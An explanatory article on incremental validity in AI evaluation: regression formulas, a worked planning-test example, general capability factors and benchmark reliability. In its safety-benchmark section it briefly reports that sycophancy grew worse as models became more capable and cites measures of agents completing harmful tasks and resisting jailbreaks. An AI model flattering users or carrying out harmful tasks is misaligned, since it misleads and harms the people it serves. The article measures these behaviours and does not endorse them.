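# Incremental validity in AI evaluation: does a measured ability predict anything the other scores do not?

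## What it means for a test to add predictive information

Incremental validity is the extent to which a test improves the prediction of an outcome over existing measures. The term comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities and traits. A psychologist might ask whether a test of emotional intelligence improves predictions of job performance that an employer already makes from an ordinary ability test. People who evaluate AI systems make similar claims about benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to score models. A researcher might report that scores on a new benchmark for planning, creativity or professional work predict something useful even among models that do equally well on all the other benchmarks. If so, the new benchmark provides information that the existing scores lack. It may also measure a separate ability, but that is harder to establish.

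In a hypothetical example, a team has scores for 100 AI models on a new planning test, X. It also has a general capability index, Z, which summarises each model's performance on many benchmarks as a single number. The outcome, Y, is each model's success rate on long agent tasks, in which it works through many steps with tools and little supervision. The team wants to know whether X helps predict Y when Z is already known.

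Y is the outcome the tests should predict, which psychologists call the criterion. X is the focal test, whose added predictive value is in question, and Z is the control measure, the existing score that X must improve on. Planning itself is a construct, an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly and that evaluators infer from scores. That inference can be wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. A planning test that mostly rewarded models for getting the answer format right would have poor construct validity, even if its builders had marked the answers carefully.

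Plain predictive validity is a much weaker property than incremental validity. A test has it if its scores go together with a later outcome, for whatever reason. Shoe size has predictive validity for reading skill among schoolchildren, since older children have bigger feet and more years of reading behind them, but it adds nothing to the prediction once their ages are known. In the invented case, the planning test correlates 0.572 with success on long tasks (correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation). That correlation doesn't show how much of this success the team could have predicted from the capability index alone, because models that are better at nearly everything will tend to do better on both planning tests and long tasks.

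### Sechrest's recommendation

In the 1950s, some psychometricians began to ask that new tests for personnel decisions improve on the information already on file. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, credit the psychologist Lee Sechrest with the first real statement of the idea, in 1963. Sechrest was concerned with tests for practical use in schools, clinics and hiring. He thought such a test should agree with other measures of the same trait, should not merely duplicate measures of different traits, and must also predict better than the data people collect easily and routinely. At a minimum, he wanted it to improve on a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and beyond that, on simpler and cheaper tests.

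Sechrest's reason was usefulness. Beating chance is a very weak standard for a test, because nobody hires or diagnoses at random. A clinician without the test still has the patient's file and their conversation. Since the test takes extra time and money, the fair comparison is with the predictions the clinician could make without it. Sechrest also noticed that a test can do better in this comparison merely because its scores contain less measurement error than the scores it competes with.

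In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to the case history is the general capability index. It is easy to compute, and someone has often computed it already, so a new benchmark that can't improve on its predictions is of little use to someone who only wants a forecast.

Psychologists were slow to take the advice. According to Hunsley and Meyer, Garb's 1984 review of clinical assessment found only 32 studies that met its criteria, and researchers had never tested many commonly used measures for incremental validity. Personnel psychology did better, which Hunsley and Meyer find unsurprising. Employers have clear outcomes to predict, such as whether a new hire performs well or quits, and they lose money when they predict badly.

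### The regression test and its formulas

The standard test compares two regressions. Each is an equation that predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of scores, using the weights that minimise the total squared error. Analysts measure how well each equation fits with R², the share of the outcome's variance (its spread across models) that the predictions account for.

The analyst regresses Y on the control Z alone and notes R². Then she adds the focal test X and refits the equation. R² cannot fall, because a weight of zero on X would reproduce the first fit. So she checks how much it rises, and whether the rise is larger than sampling error would tend to produce if X added nothing.

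The order of entry matters because X and Z usually overlap in what they predict. Entering Z first credits the whole overlap to Z, so X gets credit only for what it adds beyond Z. Hunsley and Meyer advise researchers to fix the order beforehand on theoretical grounds. Stepwise regression instead sets the order from the correlations in the sample, so it tends to fit chance patterns in that sample.

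Two kinds of correlation express the same result, and people mix them up. Both start from residuals. Regress X on Z, subtract the predicted X scores from the actual ones, and what remains is how much better or worse each model does on the planning test than its capability index would suggest. One can do the same to Y. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, so it takes Z out of both variables. Writing r(XY) for the correlation of X with Y, it equals

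partial = [r(XY) − r(XZ) · r(ZY)] / √{[1 − r(XZ)²] · [1 − r(ZY)²]}

A semi-partial correlation takes Z out of only one of the two. If the analyst correlates the residuals of X with Y left whole, she gets

semi-partial = [r(XY) − r(XZ) · r(ZY)] / √[1 − r(XZ)²]

The numerator in both formulas is the observed correlation between X and Y minus the correlation they would have if they were related only through Z.

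This semi-partial correlation, which removes Z from X but not from Y, is the one whose square equals the rise in R² (Wuensch, 2013, *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*). Z must not be removed from Y because R² is a share of all the variance in Y. The squared partial correlation is a share of only the variance in Y that Z leaves unexplained, so it is larger than the rise in R² whenever Z predicts some of Y and X adds anything. An analyst can easily compute a different semi-partial by accident, removing Z from Y but not from X, and the square of that one does not equal the rise in R².

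Wuensch runs the calculation on student ratings of 50 university classes. Five predictors, including the instructor's teaching skill, together account for 75.5% of the variance in the overall rating of the lectures. Without teaching skill, the other four account for 57.2%. Teaching skill therefore adds 18.3 percentage points, which matches the square of its semi-partial correlation, 0.428. Its partial correlation is 0.654. Both correlations are correct, but a reader who sees only the partial correlation will probably overestimate how much teaching skill adds.

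### The planning test, worked through

In this invented example, the planning test has a correlation of 0.572 with long-task success and 0.640 with the index, and the index has a correlation of 0.716 with long-task success. If the planning test were related to long-task success only through the index, their correlation would be 0.640 × 0.716 = 0.458. The observed correlation is 0.114 higher, so the planning test adds predictive information beyond the index.

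| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R² from Z alone | 0.716² | 0.513 |
| Partial correlation | 0.114 / √(0.590 × 0.487) | 0.212 |
| Semi-partial, residuals of X with whole Y | 0.114 / √0.590 | 0.148 |
| Rise in R² | 0.148² | 0.022 |
| R² from Z and X together | 0.513 + 0.022 | 0.535 |
| Semi-partial, whole X with residuals of Y | 0.114 / √0.487 | 0.163 (square: 0.027) |

To test whether the increment could be luck, the analyst converts the partial correlation into a t statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error. With n models and one control,

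t = partial × √[(n − 3) / (1 − partial²)]

and for 100 models this gives about 2.1. If X added nothing, and the usual assumptions about the sample held, values further from zero than about 1.98 would turn up 5% of the time. The team can therefore report a statistically significant increment. It should not feel very secure about the size: a 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.39.

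The increment is small. On its own, the planning test accounts for 32.7% of the variance in long-task success, and the index already accounts for about 93% of that. Hunsley and Meyer suggest this ratio of shared to total predictive power as one way to judge whether a test is worth using. They also suggest rough benchmarks for the semi-partial correlation: ideally about 0.30 for a second predictor, while 0.15 to 0.20 is reasonable by the third step, where predictors inevitably overlap. The planning test is the second predictor here, and its semi-partial correlation is 0.148.

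Personnel selection has produced larger increments than the planning test. Hunsley and Meyer cite Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 meta-analysis, in which adding work samples to tests of general mental ability raised the multiple correlation (the square root of R²) with job performance from 0.51 to 0.63. Adding the planning test raised the multiple correlation with its own outcome from 0.716 to 0.731.

A small increment can still be worth having. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1959 that one should ask whether better prediction leads to better treatment for the patient, and a similar question applies to AI evaluation. Two points of R² might more than justify the test if the planning score would lead somebody to choose a different model for an expensive job, while a much larger rise that changed no decision would be of only academic interest.

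The regression gives some evidence that planning-test scores contain information about long-task success that index scores do not. It does not establish whether planning itself matters for that success, because the index is an imperfect measure of general capability and the planning test may be measuring some of the general capability that the index misses.

### Claims about scores and claims about abilities

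Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe a common inference they call the argument for predictive utility. A researcher finds that measurements of a construct correlate with an outcome after controlling for existing measures, and concludes that the construct is a useful predictor over and above them. They locate the usual error in the step from measurements to the construct, which researchers barely notice because they were interested in the construct from the start. For example, a researcher studying school vouchers wants to show that vouchers go with better grades after controlling for income, not just for one survey question about income bracket.

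The claim that the planning test adds predictive information can be about scores or about abilities. The score-level claim is that, among models with the same index score, those with higher planning scores tend to do better on long tasks. The ability-level claim is that, among models with the same general capability, better planners tend to do better on long tasks. The score-level claim can be true even if the ability-level claim is false, because the index and the planning test could both be rough measures of general capability, and two rough measures of one ability usually predict better than one.

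Which claim a person needs depends on how they will use it. A company buying a model for long tasks needs only the score-level claim, because the planning test can improve its forecast even if it does so only by effectively measuring general capability a second time. Hunsley and Meyer write of clinical tests that a gain purely from better reliability helps someone who wants accurate predictions but doesn't show that the test contributes unique information. The company still needs the gain to hold for models outside the original hundred and to be worth the cost of running the test.

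A builder who names a benchmark after an ability needs the ability-level claim. Someone who publishes a "planning benchmark" and defends it by its increment over general capability is claiming that planning produces the increment. If the builder cannot support that claim, the honest description is "a test that improves predictions of long-task success", which is still a respectable thing to have built.

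A safety evaluator who only wants to flag some models for closer inspection can rely on predictive scores, as the buyer can. But the arguments that safety evaluators most want to make are about abilities, such as that a model could not carry out a long harmful task because it plans badly, or that developers should set a separate warning threshold for planning. Those arguments have to hold for models trained differently from the ones in the sample, and a correlation between two sets of scores gives little assurance of that unless the evaluator knows what ability lies behind it. To make them, she needs the ability-level claim, and a mistake is more serious for her than for the buyer.

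### How much evidence AI benchmarks come with

Benchmark builders often provide no evidence of validity. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read and coded 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, the most recent from 2024. Only 53.4% presented evidence for the benchmark's construct validity, and an argument that the tasks resembled real coding work could count as evidence. The review also found that 35.2% of the papers compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most of the papers could not have shown whether an increment was real or due to chance.

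The figure closest to predictive validity is the 31.2% of benchmarks that Bean and colleagues report as including a comparison with a more realistic setting, but it overstates how often such comparisons were made. According to the detailed counts in their appendix, the reviewers found only 23 benchmarks whose builders had compared results with those from a more realistic setting, such as comparing scores on medical exam questions with performance in helping doctors. For another 119, the reviewers recorded that the benchmark was itself realistic. That may be true, but judging the tasks to be realistic does not test what the scores predict.

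The reviewers did not ask whether any score predicted an outcome beyond general capability, so the review gives no rate for incremental validity. The rate is unlikely to be high, since a builder who has never compared a score with an outside outcome cannot have shown that the score improves prediction of one. The exact percentages are uncertain because the review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and because the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

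### What would justify the word "planning"

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a builder cannot defend the ability-level claim with a single correlation. The claim requires a nomological network, an idea he takes from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. The network is a set of stated relations among constructs and between constructs and observable scores. On this view, "reasoning" gets its meaning from which tasks make it up, which other abilities should rise with it, and which should be unrelated to it.

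Freiesleben would have researchers write down the network of tasks and capabilities before they build any benchmark. They would then design a benchmark for each narrow task in the network. Each benchmark should sample its task fairly, agree with independently built benchmarks for the same task, and correlate with any real-world skill it stands in for. Next, the researchers would build weighted composites for broad capabilities and check whether these correlate as the network predicts. His example borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, under which reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. If the data disagree with the theory, either the tests or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first because benchmark design is immature.

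Freiesleben defends this against two rival accounts of validity. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute rather than just behave in the corresponding patterns. Researchers who study the internal workings of models may find such an attribute, but he notes that they have so far mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about particular places. Another option is to stop ascribing capabilities to models, but he considers that too restrictive, since ascribing capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

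The other rival is the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, in which validity depends on whether evidence supports the ways people interpret and use a score. This account requires no commitment about what exists inside a model. Freiesleben objects that it makes validity depend on so many considerations, including the ethics of test use, that it offers little help with the prior question of what the test measures. He points out that Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them. The disagreement is mostly about where to start, and Freiesleben expects the inferential account to become more useful as legal and ethical uses of benchmark scores become more prominent.

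Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that causal structures, if they exist, will leave systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. Freiesleben adds that even if they do not exist, the fit partly justifies borrowing terms from human psychology. This is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, but it is not enough for a safety evaluator, because checking the fit can rule out a bad planning test without showing that planning drives success on long tasks.

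Freiesleben's scheme also omits incremental validity. For real-world usefulness, he requires that the benchmark score correlate strongly with the relevant skill. The invented planning test, with a correlation of 0.572, might well meet that requirement without anyone checking what the capability index could predict on its own. Yet the theory he borrows for his example has a general factor at the top, so we would expect abilities to correlate positively with one another. A strong raw correlation between a planning test and long-task success would therefore appear whether planning mattered in its own right or only general capability did.

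## General capability as the rival explanation

General capability is the obvious rival explanation for the planning test's correlation with long-task success, because models that score well on one test tend to score well on very different tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared model scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and common sense. All 28 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.82.

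Scores on different human cognitive tests tend to correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained it by proposing that a general intelligence, g, influences all the scores. According to Krakauer, a single dimension usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test batteries. The figures for AI are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

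*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extreme possibilities as statistical models. In the first, each benchmark measures a separate ability, uncorrelated with the others, which is the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. In the second, one general ability explains everything the scores share, and the rest is error. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings, where a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the general ability. The ten benchmarks in the 156-model analysis all had loadings above 0.76, so under the second model any two of them would correlate at more than 0.76², or about 0.58.

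Almost any AI test will therefore predict almost any outcome that depends on capability. A crossword test would very likely correlate with success on long agent tasks, but that would not show that the tasks require skill at crosswords.

### Four ways to build the index

The simplest general capability index is an average. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) averaged each model's standardised scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Standardising rescales each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the benchmark with the most spread-out scores does not dominate the average.

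A principal component takes its weights from the data. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, standardised scores on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weights that made the weighted total vary as much as possible across models. (The squared weights must sum to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance.) That total is the first principal component. It captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, which have had no training as assistants. A principal component is often close to a simple average. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, the weights all lay between 0.44 and 0.46, and exactly equal weights would be 0.447.

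A common factor looks similar but rests on a different assumption, as Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains. The factor model writes a model's benchmark scores as

x = Lf + e

where f holds the model's abilities, L holds the loading of each benchmark on each ability, and e holds whatever is peculiar to a single benchmark, including measurement error. Principal components amount to the same equation with e set to zero. If one benchmark in the index marks models down for untidy formatting, a principal component counts some of the untidiness as low capability, whereas a factor model can assign it to e.

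All three methods are hard to use when models have taken different tests, as they usually have. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and could fill only 42% of the cells. Scale linking handles the missing scores by assuming that each model has one ability, that each benchmark has its own difficulty, and that a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The analyst then estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the available scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can be placed on one scale because other models took both of theirs. However, because the method assumes a single ability, it treats a model's unusual strength in planning as error.

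The choice of benchmarks for the index probably matters more than the formula. Wang and colleagues warn that MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge, so their adjusted results hold only for a composite of those two. Even these two benchmarks can correlate differently with the same test. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work, accuracy (averaged over safe and unsafe records) correlated 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA.

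In the invented example, if Z consisted of knowledge exams, the planning test might improve prediction beyond Z merely because it requires some skill with tools. If Z consisted mostly of agent tasks, that improvement might disappear, and the team would have learned mainly that its planning test resembles agent tasks.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren and colleagues built their index to test a suspicion about AI safety research. Scores on safety benchmarks were rising, and some of them might have risen simply because models had become more capable. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting such gains as progress on safety. They correlated scores on safety benchmarks with the capability index, and also with training compute, the amount of calculation that went into each model. These are some of their results for chat models:

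| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading of long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.888 | 0.916 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoidance of social stereotypes | 0.285 | 0.028 |
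| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.499 | −0.316 |
| Sycophancy test | Not merely repeating the user's views | −0.668 | −0.668 |

The capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.40 low. By that standard, TruthfulQA counted as another capability benchmark. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. The result for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, depended on the measure used. The Brier score correlated 0.955 with accuracy among chat models, while root-mean-square calibration error correlated only 0.201.

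These correlations do not test incremental validity. A correlation of 0.812 leaves about a third of the variance in TruthfulQA rankings unexplained, and that third might be noise or predict something useful. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures a distinct ability, since random scores would also produce one. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

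Later work gives a more mixed picture. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe actions as agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the LMArena rating, which is based on users' votes between pairs of answers. But that rating is a loose proxy for general capability, since its predecessor correlated 0.621 with the index that Ren and colleagues built.

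Wang and colleagues then tested whether any of three agent-safety benchmarks helped predict success on customer-service tasks beyond what their index already predicted, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The index correlated 0.60 with success on those tasks. After adjusting for it, they found no detectable association between success and any of the three benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing, because with so few models they could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more.

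Wang and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. They read this mainly as agreement between two tests of harmful compliance. General capability could explain little of the correlation, because it correlated only 0.08 with jailbreak resistance.

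### Model size behind the general factor

A general factor shows that scores rise together but doesn't explain why. One obvious cause is size, since models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more training data do better at most things. The compute column above closely follows the capability column for the benchmarks at the top. Kearns set out to find how much of the general factor was due to size.

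He used 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. He took their scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm, drawing logical deductions and tracking shuffled objects. Correlations between tasks ran from 0.11 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.64.

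He then predicted each task from size alone, with the curve

score = c + (1 − c) / {1 + exp[−α(log n − β)]}

Here n is the number of parameters and c is the score a model would get by guessing. β sets how large a model must be to score well above guessing, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that size. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted these predictions from the scores, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So parameter count accounts for part of the positive manifold, but models of the same size still differ considerably in overall performance.

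Kearns draws a stronger conclusion from his factor models. An ordinary model with five factors produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Log size explained 47.4% of the variance in that factor. He then fitted what he calls the structured capabilities model, which combines scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from size) with latent factors:

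B′ = L[w log n] + E

B′ contains the benchmark scores, transformed to straighten their S-shaped curves, and w sets how strongly each ability depends on size. The model assumes that size affects the abilities, which in turn affect the scores, and it allows for error. In this model, the dominant factor was replaced by two of similar weight, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a third that explained 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusory proxy for size.

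Kearns's own results make it doubtful that adding size broke up the dominant factor. The structured model differs from the ordinary one by both adding size and straightening the scores. Kearns also fitted a model that straightened the scores without adding size, and its three main factors took 41%, 37% and 14%. This split is almost the same as the structured model's, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from size. The factors may also correlate with one another in all of these models, and a general ability could survive in those correlations. Adding size did improve scores on two criteria that weigh fit against complexity, although the absolute measures of fit got slightly worse.

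Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and using the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict the hidden scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Size alone did far worse than either, even with that task excluded. This is evidence against the idea that the general factor is just model size, since ability estimates from other benchmarks evidently contain a lot of information that parameter counts lack.

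For the planning test, then, log size is a sensible extra control wherever developers disclose it, but it can't replace the capability index.

### Release date as a second shared trend

Developers often keep model sizes secret. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models, but he had release dates for all of them. Benchmark scores tend to rise with release date as well as with size, because later models benefit from better data and training methods, and their developers have had more time to work on the benchmarks people care about. Two tests with no ability in common would still correlate across several years of models if scores on both had been rising.

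Krakauer tested whether release date accounts for the general factor, using the 19 models that had scores on all of MMLU, GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (coding). A linear trend in release date explained 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. Subtracting each benchmark's trend left a measure of how good a model was for its date. This weakened the general factor but did not eliminate it. The share of variance captured by the first principal component fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71.

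Another way to limit the trend's effect is to compare models released close together. Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers adopted different designs. He may be right, but with only seven models in each group, one unusual model can change the percentage a lot.

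The team with the planning test could add release date to its regression. If the increment then vanished, it might have reflected little more than newer models doing better on both the planning test and the outcome being predicted.

### An index that contains the test itself

Krakauer next removed the first component from the five benchmarks' scores and correlated the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the mean was −0.24. He argues that if one factor fully explained the scores, the correlations would be near zero, with random signs. He therefore reads the negative ones as trade-offs between kinds of task, which the general factor had hidden.

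But Krakauer had made the component out of the same five benchmarks. Suppose that k standardised benchmarks have equal loadings. Removing the first component then amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its scores, so the residuals for every model sum to zero. A model can be above its average on some benchmarks only by being below it on others. A sum that is always zero has no variance, so if each residual has variance v and the average covariance between pairs is c,

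0 = kv + k(k − 1)c

and the average correlation, c/v, is −1/(k − 1). For five benchmarks this is −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25.

The result holds even if the five benchmarks measure only one general ability plus independent noise. Since Krakauer's loadings are almost equal, he would have found a mean close to −0.24 whether or not any trade-off existed. He also notes that four negative correlations among four benchmarks kept their sign from one period to the next. The built-in average for four benchmarks is −0.33, so the stable signs are weak confirmation.

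The residual correlations varied widely around the average of −0.25. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at −0.80. The same grouping appears in the correlations adjusted for release date, which avoid the problem because Krakauer had removed no component from them. There the first two pairs correlated at 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. This is some evidence that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate in these 19 models, but it doesn't show that being better at one makes a model worse at the other, since 0.47 is still positive.

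Krakauer's formal test found no second component, but the first was so large that the test could hardly have found one. To pass, the second component needed an eigenvalue above 1.48. An eigenvalue is the variance a component accounts for, with each benchmark counting as 1. The five eigenvalues have to total 5, and the first was 4.50, which left about 0.5 for the other four together.

The planning team would make the same mistake if Z included X and Y. If both were in an index of five equally loaded benchmarks, a planning test that added nothing would have a partial correlation of about −0.25 with the outcome, and a test that did add something could have one near zero. The bias shrinks as the index grows, to about −0.05 with 20 benchmarks, but it is easy to avoid by computing Z without X or Y.

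### Who gets credit for the overlap

Even with a clean index, one can object to how the regression assigns credit. In the invented example, the planning test (X) and the index (Z) together explain 53.5% of the variance in long-task success. Of this, 2.2 percentage points are unique to the planning test, 20.8 are unique to the index, and 30.5 are shared. Because the team enters Z first, it credits all the shared points to general capability. If it entered X first, the planning test would get 32.7 points and the index 20.8, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

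Suppose planning helps models write proofs and programs, and the index is full of both. Better planners then score higher on the index because they plan better, so holding the index constant removes part of the ability the team wants to study. If instead some general quality of a model separately improves its planning and its long-task success, the team is right to hold the index constant. Both accounts can produce the same correlations among planning scores, long-task success and the index.

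Controls for size and date have the same weakness, because larger and later models may succeed at long tasks partly by planning better. We also can't assume that a general factor causes anything. Krakauer describes several theories of human intelligence in which g only summarises many overlapping or mutually reinforcing processes. If general capability is likewise a summary of planning, recall and other skills, it seems odd to attribute to it the success that those skills produced.

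A buyer needs only the score-level claim, so they can ignore most of this and enter Z first. The ability-level claim needs a separate argument for the order of entry, because the regression can't justify it. An experiment that improved a model's planning without changing its other skills would help a great deal.

Psychologists have argued over the same issue for decades, mostly in the context of hiring. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* summarises the dispute. A series of studies since the 1990s found that most of ability tests' power to predict job and training performance comes from g, and that specific abilities often add little or nothing. Murphy called that conclusion premature in 2017, and a 2024 study reported larger increments for specific abilities that closely match the outcome. Mathematical knowledge has been an exception for some time.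 In 2016 Cucina and colleagues found that it improved predictions of high school grades beyond g in both datasets they examined.

The college-grades study draws on Project TALENT, a survey of American high school students that began in 1960. It covers 35,932 students who took 59 tests of mental ability and later earned a degree. Its measure of g is the first principal component of those tests. The choice of tests affected this measure, as the choice of benchmarks affects measures of general capability in AI. A version of g without the general-knowledge tests correlated 0.88 with the full version, so the two shared about 77% of their variance.

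The comparison between g and the specific tests was also uneven, because g was measured more reliably. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not measurement error. Among these students it was 0.97 for the general score, 0.78 for the mathematics knowledge test, 0.50 for the main vocabulary test and 0.01 for the test of practical knowledge. A specific test might therefore fail to add anything to g either because the ability doesn't matter or because the test measures it badly. An AI index made from two or five benchmarks averages over far fewer tests than one made from 59, so its advantage in reliability over a single benchmark may be smaller.

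## How reliable AI benchmark scores are

An evaluator who repeats the planning test with new questions, or with the prompt reworded, will usually get a somewhat different score for every model. Psychometricians split each observed score into a true score and an error. The true score is the average over all the repetitions that the evaluator would regard as equivalent, and the error is the departure from that average on one occasion. If errors are unrelated to true scores, then across a set of models

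reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable, following a psychometric convention. The correlation between observed and true scores is the square root of the reliability (*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, 2026), so if a test's reliability is 0.80, its observed scores correlate about 0.89 with the true scores.

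The term "true score" is slightly misleading, because a model's true score on a planning test is only its long-run average on that kind of test, and that average may depend a good deal on skills other than planning.

### Where the error comes from

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its builders could have written. Language models also generate answers partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add up to the total. For a benchmark of n questions with k generated answers to each, *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives

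variance of the score = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

Here μ is the model's average chance of answering correctly, and σ is the standard deviation of that chance across questions. Suppose there are 200 questions, μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.4. With one answer per question, the score has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Unlimited reruns would remove the first term but still leave a standard deviation of 2.8 points, because reruns don't add new questions.

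That remainder overstates the error when the goal is only to rank models. If all the models answer the same 200 questions, an unusually hard set lowers every score and changes the ranking only to the extent that it suits some models better than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows that models with similar accuracy tend to perform similarly on individual questions, so comparing them question by question can cancel much of the data noise.

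Error from prompt wording is harder to reduce because it affects all the questions at once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that error from the choice of prompt, grader or temperature (the setting for how random the answers are) does not shrink as the evaluator adds questions. Most published confidence intervals ignore this error. In the paper's simulations, such intervals miss the true value more often as the benchmark grows, because they narrow around a score that is still inaccurate.

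The test harness, the software that puts questions to a model and extracts its answers, can matter even more. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) scored 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an older public evaluation project. The mean rank correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks but 0.25 on four others, where models had to write an answer that exactly matched a stored label. Desai and colleagues think the likely cause is that HELM's prompts included worked examples and their own did not. Both averages are very rough because the projects had only three models in common, and three models without ties can produce only four rank correlations (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1). Desai and colleagues dropped the four benchmarks, which seems wise even though the evidence against them is weak.

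### Estimating reliability

The cheapest estimate needs only one run of the test. The evaluator divides the questions into two random halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores across models. This correlation describes a test half as long, so it is too low for the full test. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the correction in 1910. If a test has reliability R, a test m times as long has reliability

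mR / [1 + (m − 1)R]

provided that the extra questions are comparable and their errors independent. Making a test m times as long multiplies the true variance of the total score by m² but the error variance only by m, because independent errors partly cancel. For two halves, m is 2.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in 33 frontier models answering MMLU questions. Scores from two halves of the question set correlated at 0.868, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.93 for the full set. The difference between each model's score in applied subjects and its average in formal and scientific ones was much less reliable, with a median correlation between halves of 0.249, or 0.40 after correction. Subtracting one score from another removes the true differences between models that both scores share but keeps the errors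 of both. Incremental claims face a similar difficulty because they concern the part of a planning score that the index does not account for.

Cronbach's alpha does the same job as split halves without requiring a choice of halves. For k questions it is, as *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) sets out,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total score)

If the questions had nothing in common, the two variances would be equal and alpha would be zero. Alpha rises when models that pass one question tend to pass the others. The version for right-or-wrong questions is called KR-20, after Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson.

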